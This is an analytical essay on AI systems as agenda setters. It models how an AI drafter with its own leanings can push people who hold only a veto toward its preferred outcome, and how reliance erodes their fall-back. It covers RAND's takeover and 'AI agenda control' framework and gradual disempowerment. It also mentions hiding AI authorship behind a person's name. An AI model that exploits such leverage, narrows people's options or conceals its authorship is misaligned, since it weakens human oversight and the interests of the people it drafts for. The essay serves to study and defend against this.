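Only the Commission can propose laws, but Parliament and the Council can suggest subjects. Under Article 225, a majority of all members of Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Council has a similar right. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons, although Garrett and Tsebelis wrote that it must comply and therefore can't keep issues off the agenda. Parliament made only three such requests up to 1999. When Ursula von der Leyen sought Parliament's support to lead the Commission in 2019, she promised to answer Parliament's requests with legislation, but the promise came with conditions and didn't change the treaty.

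Even when the Commission must answer Parliament's request for a law, it chooses what to propose. If Parliament asks for a law at 8, the Commission can propose one at 5. Parliament would need a treaty change to introduce its own bills. After a conference on the EU's future ended in May 2022, Parliament called on the governments to start the process of amending the treaties, but they haven't changed Article 225.

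The heads of the national governments, who meet as the European Council, can't pass laws, but they set the EU's general priorities and often call for particular proposals. Refusing would be awkward for the Commission, which needs the same governments' votes in the Council of the EU. In *Setting the EU's agenda in time of crises*, Bocquillon and Kassim dispute the view that the European Council has displaced the Commission as the EU's main agenda setter, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of how the two work together.

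Kreppel and Oztas (2017), in *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?*, distinguish technical agenda setters, who prepare the formal proposal, from political ones, who also get their own priorities into law. They compare the Commission's stated priorities with the laws the EU later adopted, and point out that an agenda setter with little power over the final decision may have little political influence.

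The Commission's success in getting its proposals adopted doesn't by itself prove its influence. If it announces ten priorities and eight become law, but the heads of government had already asked for seven of those eight, the Commission may have done little more than draft what others wanted. *Power or Luck?* (Oztas and Kreppel, 2022) therefore compares the Commission's annual work programmes with the European Council's conclusions and with reports that Parliament wrote on its own initiative. It stresses the limits of the Commission's independent influence.

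This kind of comparison can also mislead, because the Commission may have persuaded the heads of government to ask for a law it already wanted, or left anything they would oppose out of its programme. Knowing who first suggested a law also doesn't show who gains from the draft. In the example with seven governments, all but the first want more integration than existing policy provides. They could ask the Commission for a law, and it could still propose 5 when government 3 had hoped for 3.

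## What the models predict if AI drafts every option

Suppose AI systems write every proposal a government considers, and people understand each proposal perfectly but can only approve or refuse it. The AI is then the setter, and people hold a veto. The model applies even if the AI doesn't want anything, because its ideal point is just the option it would draft if nobody could refuse.

No government works like this yet. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write regulations. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee gathered that staff would proofread. Officials would still choose the subjects and could rewrite the drafts. People may well hand over drafting before they hand over approval. In a negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants kept asking an AI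 for proposals but soon decided for themselves whether to accept one.

### When an AI drafter would have a setter's power

The AI has a setter's power only if nobody else can draft. A person who can write her own version as easily as the AI can gets her ideal point, whatever the AI proposes. Even when only the AI can draft, its power works against a person only if its aims differ from hers. If its ideal point is 0.05 from hers, the outcome is never more than 0.05 from her ideal point.

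The AI's advantage also depends on how well it can predict what she will accept. Kartik and colleagues found that an unsure proposer may do best to offer a menu of options, which often gives the veto holder her ideal point. But an AI that drafts for the same person every day has a record of everything she has approved and refused, so it may not stay unsure for long. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, ask whether an AI with enough data about someone could predict her decisions to any desired accuracy. If it could, she would lose the protection that private preferences give her.

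People could try to protect themselves by committing in advance to refuse certain drafts. In December 2026, Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned a similar measure, a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making (NPR, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026). But a commitment works only if people can tell when someone has broken it, and Krell did not explain how they would tell. A rule against approving any bill that costs more than a stated sum would be easier to enforce.

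A group that approves proposals by majority vote is more exposed to the drafter's advantage than one person with a veto, as in Ali and colleagues' model of repeated proposals.

Finally, the AI's power depends on what happens after a refusal, and relying on AI can change that even if everything else stays the same.

### How reliance can make a veto worthless

Suppose an AI drafts a bus timetable every season for a city council to approve. On a scale of how much service to run, the council's ideal is 0.5 and the AI's is 1. If the council refuses the timetable, the city's planners have to run the buses themselves and can manage 0.4. The council accepts anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so the AI proposes 0.6.

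Over the next ten years the planners retire, and the city doesn't replace them because the AI does their work. A refusal would now leave the city with no buses, so the fall-back is 0. The council accepts anything from 0 to 1, and the AI proposes 1.

The council has the same right to refuse as before, but the right has lost all its value. Without a veto, the council would get 1, which is 0.5 from its ideal. The veto is worth however much closer it brings the outcome:

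| Fall-back | AI's proposal | Distance from the council's ideal | Worth of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The council approves the timetable in all three cases, so its voting record would look the same before and after it lost its influence.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model one way a fall-back could decline. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular case. People who get good advice from AI put less effort into learning, so they also add less to the shared knowledge, and everyone else loses too. According to the Stone Center's summary of this work, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but the loss of knowledge outweighs the benefits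 when AI agents are very accurate. Lawmakers could lose skills in a similar way. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that those who depend on AI may never learn the craft of writing laws.

A fall-back can also get worse for reasons unrelated to skill. In 2025, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the US Department of Government Efficiency proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. If a rule is repealed before a replacement is in place, whoever approves the replacement must choose between the new draft and no rule.

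### Whose aims the AI serves

The setter model's prediction depends on the AI's ideal point, but not on whether that point reflects the AI's own aims or those of a company or an official. At the Transportation Department, the officials who instruct Gemini are the real proposers, and AI mainly makes them faster. The department's general counsel said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and that "good enough" rules would do.

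An official can also lose power to the AI that drafts for him. Suppose the fall-back is 0, the public's ideal is 0.5 and the official's is 0.8, and both must approve a proposal. If the official writes it, he proposes 0.8 and the public accepts. If an AI with an ideal of 1 writes it, the AI proposes 1 and both accept. The official and the public each end up 0.2 further from their ideals than if the official had written the proposal.

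The remedy depends on whose aims the AI serves. Voters can replace an official, and a city can change its supplier when a contract ends. Neither change would help if the replacement used an AI with the same leanings.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Moon and Boudreaux work at RAND, an American research organisation. Their model is about decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members.

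Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. For example, a five-person council that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. If AI systems take over two seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people.

They call this kind of change AI enfranchisement. People can also lose agency through disenfranchisement, when fewer of them take part in decisions, or through "AI agenda control", when an AI has no vote but shapes which options people consider. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the subtlest of these changes, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

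The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Boudreaux thinks people might never recover from it. AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and it would be expensive to remove AI from so many institutions. Lost skills and expensive removal would both leave people with a bad fall-back in bargaining.

Counting coalitions is more practical than using bargaining models in one respect, because it doesn't require knowing what anybody wants. But it doesn't show how much each member of a coalition gains. In the bus example, a new timetable needs both the AI's proposal and the council's approval, so the only coalition that can change the service is the two of them together. A count of coalitions would therefore stay the same if the fall-back dropped from 0.4 to 0, even though the council would go from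 getting nearly its own favourite timetable to getting the AI's.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. In the basic setter model, people never override the AI, however bad the fall-back is, because it proposes only what they will accept. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which comes closer to measuring the fall-back.

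### If institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI does the work, elections may continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

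In the bus example, refusing became worse for the council. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that refusal will stop hurting the setter. This would make no difference in the basic setter model, where the setter knows what will pass and never faces a refusal, but it matters if the setter is unsure what will pass.

Suppose the fall-back is 0 and a government with an ideal of 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that its citizens' ideal is 0.5 and a 30% chance that it is 0.3. A proposal of 0.6 would certainly pass, while a proposal of 1 would pass 70% of the time. If the government loses only the policy when citizens refuse, it does better by proposing 1, because the average policy is then 0.7 rather than 0.6.

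Suppose that citizens who refuse also stop working or paying taxes, and that this is as bad for the government as losing another 0.5 in policy. Proposing 1 is then worth only 0.55 to the government on average, so it proposes 0.6, which is close to what citizens with an ideal of 0.5 want. Once AI can replace the citizens' work, the government goes back to proposing 1, even though the citizens' fall-back hasn't changed.

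*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But the fall-back can worsen without further progress, since a city can replace its planners with the AI systems it already has.

### Objections

An AI that people direct may have no stake in the outcome. If it drafts exactly what the approver wants, the setter's advantage disappears. But a drafter with no aims can still do harm. Suppose an AI's proposals land at random between 0 and 1. A council with an ideal of 0.5 and a fall-back of 0 accepts them all, and ends up 0.25 from its ideal on average. With a fall-back of 0.4, it refuses any proposal more than 0.1 from its ideal, and the average distance is 0.09.

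Mitelut and colleagues argue that even an AI that does what people intend, and doesn't seek power, can narrow their options and change what they want. In their simulations, AI systems that could affect people's values sometimes changed people's goals drastically, even when the systems had ten to a hundred times less influence than other factors. The setter model would not show this as a loss, because if the council's ideal moves from 0.5 to 1, a timetable at 1 is exactly what it wants.

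People might also ask for another draft. If the AI has to write whatever they ask for, they are the real proposers. If it doesn't, asking for a new draft may achieve little, because a setter that knows the council will accept 1 has no reason to offer less the second time. A setter that is unsure what the council will accept may lower its offer, but Ali and colleagues found that this can depend on what the two sides expect of each other. A developer that fixes a system's behaviour for millions of users may find it easy to refuse concessions.

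In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) tested such requests in 60 games in which one language model played three representatives. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three had to approve it. In one game, a veto would leave the first, second and third representatives with 41, 42 and 42 points respectively. The second asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 points, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it.

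In all 60 games, the representative making the request asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended in a deal. When the proposer also saw how many representatives would gain from each plan, 31 games ended in a deal. Vetoes stopped every harmful plan but couldn't bring the requested one to a vote.

The proposer in that game did badly too. It could have proposed a plan worth 57 points to itself, 47 to the second representative and 50 to the third, as the setter in the theory would have done. A more capable model might find that plan, but the second representative would still get 11 points less than she had asked for.

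Another objection is that developers compete, so people could get drafts from several AI systems. This helps if developers earn more when customers choose their drafts, because each then gains by moving closer to what the customer wants. But a developer can do this only if it knows which way its system leans and can change it. If the leaning comes from training data that every developer uses, all the drafts may lean the same way. Proposers who want the same policy, and don't care whose draft is chosen, also have little reason to offer the customer something better than the others do.

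*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs from different model families increasingly resemble one another. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the baseline and the range of models compared.

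The overall similarity of the AI systems may not be the best measure for a veto holder. Suppose her ideal is 0.5, the fall-back is 0 and each system drafts its own favourite option. If the systems' favourites are 0.9 and 1, her closest option is 0.4 from her ideal. Adding a system whose favourite is 0.4 gives her an option only 0.1 away, no matter how similar the other two are.

### What would keep a veto valuable

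Requiring people to approve every proposal isn't enough to limit what the AI can get them to accept, since the council in the bus example approved every timetable. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence, including mandatory human oversight, to be mostly stopgaps.

One such limit is a fallback that people can accept. If the city keeps enough planners to run the service at 0.4, the AI can't get more than 0.6. But because the council never refuses, the planners never have to run the buses, and keeping them looks like a waste of money. The city could have them run the service for a week each year, which would also show whether they still can.

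The AI could also be required to offer a menu. If it chooses the options freely, it can offer 1 alongside two timetables that nobody wants. But if the options must run from 0 to 1 with gaps of no more than 0.2, the council can always get within 0.1 of its ideal, even with a fall-back of 0. A law can offer a menu by leaving a figure open. Kartik and colleagues note that a bill authorising spending up to a limit in effect lets the executive choose any amount below it. A menu can still mislead if its options share a flaw. For example, the timetables could have different numbers of buses but all provide too little service to the same suburb.

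A right to amend protects the council if amending takes little effort. Suppose the council can change any draft to 0.5, but the effort is as bad for it as moving the timetable 0.1 further from its ideal. The AI then proposes 0.6 even if the fall-back is 0, because the council would amend anything higher. At present, amending may be the harder part. According to Stan, congressional lawyers say that fixing AI-drafted bills takes longer than drafting them, so they might do better to start afresh.

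People who can write their own proposals don't need to rely on the AI's. *Propose or Vote* (2025) studies a procedure in which each member of a group chooses either to make a proposal or to vote. With an odd number of members, the only equilibrium is for the median member to propose her own ideal and for everyone else to vote. For even-numbered groups, one version adds an AI voter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. These could make rival drafts easier to produce, as long as the delegates don't share the setter's leanings.

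These protections can fail together. In the bus example, the same planners would run the service after a refusal, amend the AI's timetable and write a rival one. When they retire, the fall-back service gets worse, and amending the AI's timetable or writing a rival one becomes harder at the same time.

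## How people respond to proposals made by AI

In the setter model, a veto holder only compares a proposal with the fall-back, so she doesn't care whether a person or a machine wrote it. But real people often refuse offers they resent, so human proposers tend to ask for less. If people resent a machine's offer less, an AI could ask for more than a person could.

### Low offers from computers

Early experiments suggested that people react less strongly to machines. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) found that people accepted unequal splits more often when a computer had picked them at random than when another player had chosen them. *The neural basis of economic decision-making in the ultimatum game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) also found that people refused fewer low offers from a computer than from a person. A computer that picks numbers at random isn't trying to cheat anyone,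 and refusing its offer doesn't punish anybody.

In *Money talks* (2014), 28 participants received offers of either half or a fifth of the money, and refused 34% of the offers from people but only 18% of those from computers. The published averages imply that they accepted 64% to 74% of the low offers from computers and 32% to 42% of those from people. A computer that always offered 20 out of 100 units would therefore have kept 51 to 59 on average, while a person making the same offer would have kept 26 to 34. Even the computer would probably have done slightly better by offering 40, which people almost always accept in ordinary ultimatum games.

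Other experiments found weaker effects or none. In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* (2012), one analysis showed that people refused more unfair offers from humans than from computers, but another analysis of the same data found no clear sign that this gap was larger for unfair offers than for fair ones. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) added a third player who received a share but had no say. Responders accepted 53% of the computer's offers and 52% of people's.

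### Low offers from language models

A language model can adjust its offer to the situation, and it may be bargaining for someone who will keep the money. Recent studies have produced conflicting results on whether people are still more tolerant of offers from a machine than from a person.

Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) offered people a split that gave them 10 cents and their partner 90. People were more willing to accept it if they believed the partner was an AI, according to Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*. The researchers had also asked people to rate how AI and a typical human make decisions, on a scale from feeling to reason, with 9 at the reason end. People gave AI 8.35 and the typical human 4.33, PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* reports. People may find a mean offer less insulting if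 they think no feeling lies behind it.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found the opposite in a much larger experiment with 2,905 people. The lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 out of 10 when ChatGPT made the offer on another participant's behalf, compared with 4.12 when the participant made it themselves. The difference is statistically significant but tiny.

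People also seem to think refusing a machine is more justified than refusing a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge choices in these games, and paid them extra if they guessed the most common answer. People rated it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a language model acting for someone than one from a human. They were judging other people's choices, though, and someone with money at stake may act differently.

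A third result, from *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), is that people treat human and AI bargaining partners alike. In the experiment, 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points, either with each other or with the language model GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could then refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal multiplied what the first player could earn by 0.6 and what the second could earn by 0.4.

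Backward induction predicts an opening offer of 16. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 60 to that player one stage earlier. The second player could therefore keep at most 40 in the middle stage, which would be worth 16 at the start. GPT-5.4 instead opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games.

People accepted 86.0% of the AI's offers of less than half, and 85.3% of such offers from other people. In another version, the experimenters told participants that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, which meant that points given to the AI could go to another participant. Acceptance rose to 97.6%. Fu and colleagues think people were reluctant to hurt someone else by refusing. But the experimenters didn't explicitly tell participants that the points could go to another person, so some may have been thinking of their own payment.

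The size of the offers may explain part of the disagreement. Most people accept 40 out of 100 from anyone, so an offer that high can reveal little difference between human and AI proposers, whereas some people accept an offer of 10 and others refuse it. But this can't explain the result from Dvorak and colleagues, who asked for the lowest offer people would accept and still found almost no difference. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, likewise found that people generally treat human and algorithmic opponents alike. On this evidence, an AI proposer can't count on people to accept terms that they would refuse from a person.

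### What language models ask for

Most current AI models do not try to get terms that strongly favor them as proposers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), some models bargained roughly as theory predicts, while others offered more than half of the money. Overall, the models offered responders a large share, and an even larger one when the responder was human.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models with 216 people and with conventional bargaining programs in the same trading game. The conventional programs made offers designed to gain as much as possible, and other players often refused them. The language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted.

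This generosity may not last, because it depends on how developers train and instruct the models, and a company that uses one to negotiate has good reason to want a harder bargainer. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers over price and quantity. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange formal offers but not discuss them.

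### People who rewrite their own AI's proposals

The AI in these experiments bargains against the person who has to answer its proposals, whereas in *Choose Your Agent* it works for that person. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, a random draw decided which of them made the trade. The game ended after nine turns.

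The 243 participants each played three games, with a different kind of help in each, and decided on each turn whether to use it. An Advisor suggested a move, which the user could accept, change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the user had already planned. A Delegate moved for the user, who couldn't stop it. All three ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
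|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| How often players used it to make a proposal | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| How often players used it to answer one | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Effect on the group's gains, in percentage points of the possible maximum | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The other 21% of participants preferred no help. The baseline for the last row is 53.7%, the average for groups without AI in the earlier *Strategic Tradeoffs* study. The evidence for a gain from the Delegate is only suggestive, because the gain is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10).

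Users who asked the Advisor for a proposal sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time. They asked on about 55% of their turns, so roughly 39% of all proposals in those games were unchanged AI suggestions. Users who changed a suggestion more often made the trade smaller than larger. The Coach had less influence, since only 30.5% of users changed their proposal after getting its comments. When answering someone else's proposal, they kept their first decision 96% of the time.

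The researchers blame the poor results of the Advisor and Coach on this "human filter". The AI's proposals created more value than the ones people wrote themselves, and users who altered or ignored them lost some of that value. Time pressure may have made this worse, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than 10 of them to reply, which left Advisor users less time to think about its suggestion.

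The trades don't fit this explanation very well. AI-assisted proposals led to 158 completed trades in Advisor games and 160 in Delegate games, with almost the same average value. Nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total value between the two came from trades that people proposed without help, which were more numerous and more valuable in Delegate games. The AI's good offers may have improved the offers that everyone else made. Or, as the researchers acknowledge, the people who chose to play by hand when the alternative was a Delegate may have been better bargainers.

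The experiment measures what people lose when they change or ignore advice from an AI that is on their side. It doesn't test whether a rival's AI could exploit them. An Advisor has no agenda-setter's power over its user, who can write another proposal with almost no effort. If the Advisor's aims had differed from the user's, the same habit of changing or ignoring its advice would have protected the user.

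There was also little sign that the Delegates exploited the other players. In Delegate games, people who never used the AI for proposals earned slightly more than those who did. But unlike a pure veto holder, these players could propose their own trade on a later turn after refusing a bad one.

The preference for the Advisor probably extends beyond trading games. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and professional uses of AI. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. But people who can only approve or refuse an AI's draft have less protection than the Advisor's users, who could also rewrite its proposals.

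### A penalty for being seen as AI

People with conflicting interests may respond differently to proposals if an AI system drafts them. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people and no AI. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Anyone could propose a division at any time, and any two players could settle the round by agreeing on a division for ten seconds. The points lost value steadily and became worthless after two minutes.

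In a three-player game, each player saw the other two labeled "Human" or "AI". People made every decision, and no player knew their own label. In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labeled human (£0.725 against £0.879).

Players labelled AI did worse at each stage. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, the AI-labelled opponent got an average of 2.4 points in the opening offer and the Human-labelled opponent got 3.3. Players labelled AI were included in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human. They also got less when they were included, which accounted for about 71% of the gap in earnings. They earned less even in agreements that all three players accepted. It made no clear difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person.

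People here did not deal with AI on the same terms as anyone else, and this put the AI at a disadvantage. A more capable AI would have had to overcome that disadvantage before it gained anything. A simple prediction that AI will get the better of people in bargaining overlooks this because it assumes equal treatment. Part of the disadvantage may be strategic, since people might expect an AI to settle for less.

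The experiment does not test the setter's advantage, because no player controlled the proposals or had a veto. Two players who disliked a third player's terms could agree with each other. Because people made all the moves, the result also does not show how well a real AI would bargain or whether it would learn to work around the penalty.

The penalty also depends on people knowing that they are dealing with AI. When Dvorak and colleagues left participants unsure whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards humans. Participants handed decisions to ChatGPT slightly more often when the other side couldn't tell (41% of the time, compared with 38%). A drafter who fears a hostile reaction therefore has a reason to put a person's name on the proposal.

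### Letting an AI accept or refuse

People may let an AI accept or reject proposals for them, as well as draft them. This can lead proposers to offer them less. Dvorak and colleagues found that people offered 4.53 out of 10 when ChatGPT would answer for the other player, and 4.81 when the player would answer in person. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap, with average opening offers of 38.2 points to GPT-5.4 and 41.7 to a human.

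AI buyers may also be careless. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in 2025, they tended to take the first offer they received. Competition between sellers does little for a buyer that takes whichever offer arrives first, because each seller does best by quickly offering very little.

### What an approval rate can show

How often people approve an AI's proposals is the easiest thing to measure outside the laboratory. Coding agents can supply these figures because many ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, for example, can either ask before it edits a file or edit automatically. But a high approval rate can have very different causes.

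Suppose a coding agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful, and the programmer approves 95. If she refuses exactly the harmful ones, her veto works perfectly. If she barely reads the requests and refuses five roughly at random, her approval rate is still 95%, but nearly all of the harmful requests get through.

A programmer may carefully read 100 requests from an AI and find faults in 40, but have no time to do the work by hand. She then refuses only the five that are worse than missing her deadline. Her approval rate is 95%, although she would have changed more than a third of what she approved. She is in the same position as a city council that approves every bus timetable because it has no planners left.

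The approval rate also depends on which users are still asked to approve edits. A programmer who trusts the agent can switch to automatic editing, and her approvals then drop out of the count. The remaining decisions come from more cautious users or riskier tasks, so the approval rate could fall even as people relied on the agent more.

In the Osaka experiment, acceptance of the AI's proposals rose from 86.0% to 97.6% when refusing might also reduce a person's payment, even though the AI offered 40 points almost every time. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates might have concluded that the AI had started to make better offers.

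Employers and developers could run small tests to find out whether people approve an AI's requests because they don't read them carefully or because they have no good alternative. To test for inattention, they could include a few requests that any attentive reader would refuse and count the approvals. They could also give some users help with doing the work another way. If those users then refuse more of the same kind of request, they had been approving some of them for lack of a good alternative.

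Votes on laws and regulations are harder to interpret. The council in Kingsland, Georgia, wasn't told that ChatGPT had drafted its ordinances, so its votes don't show how councillors respond to a proposal they know came from AI. At the US Department of Transportation, the officials who approve a rule may have ordered the draft themselves. If so, their approval mainly shows that the draft matched their request.

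Congressional lawyers still rework AI drafts. If they accept most drafts unchanged in ten years, it could be because the drafts have improved or because the lawyers have forgotten how to write a bill from scratch.
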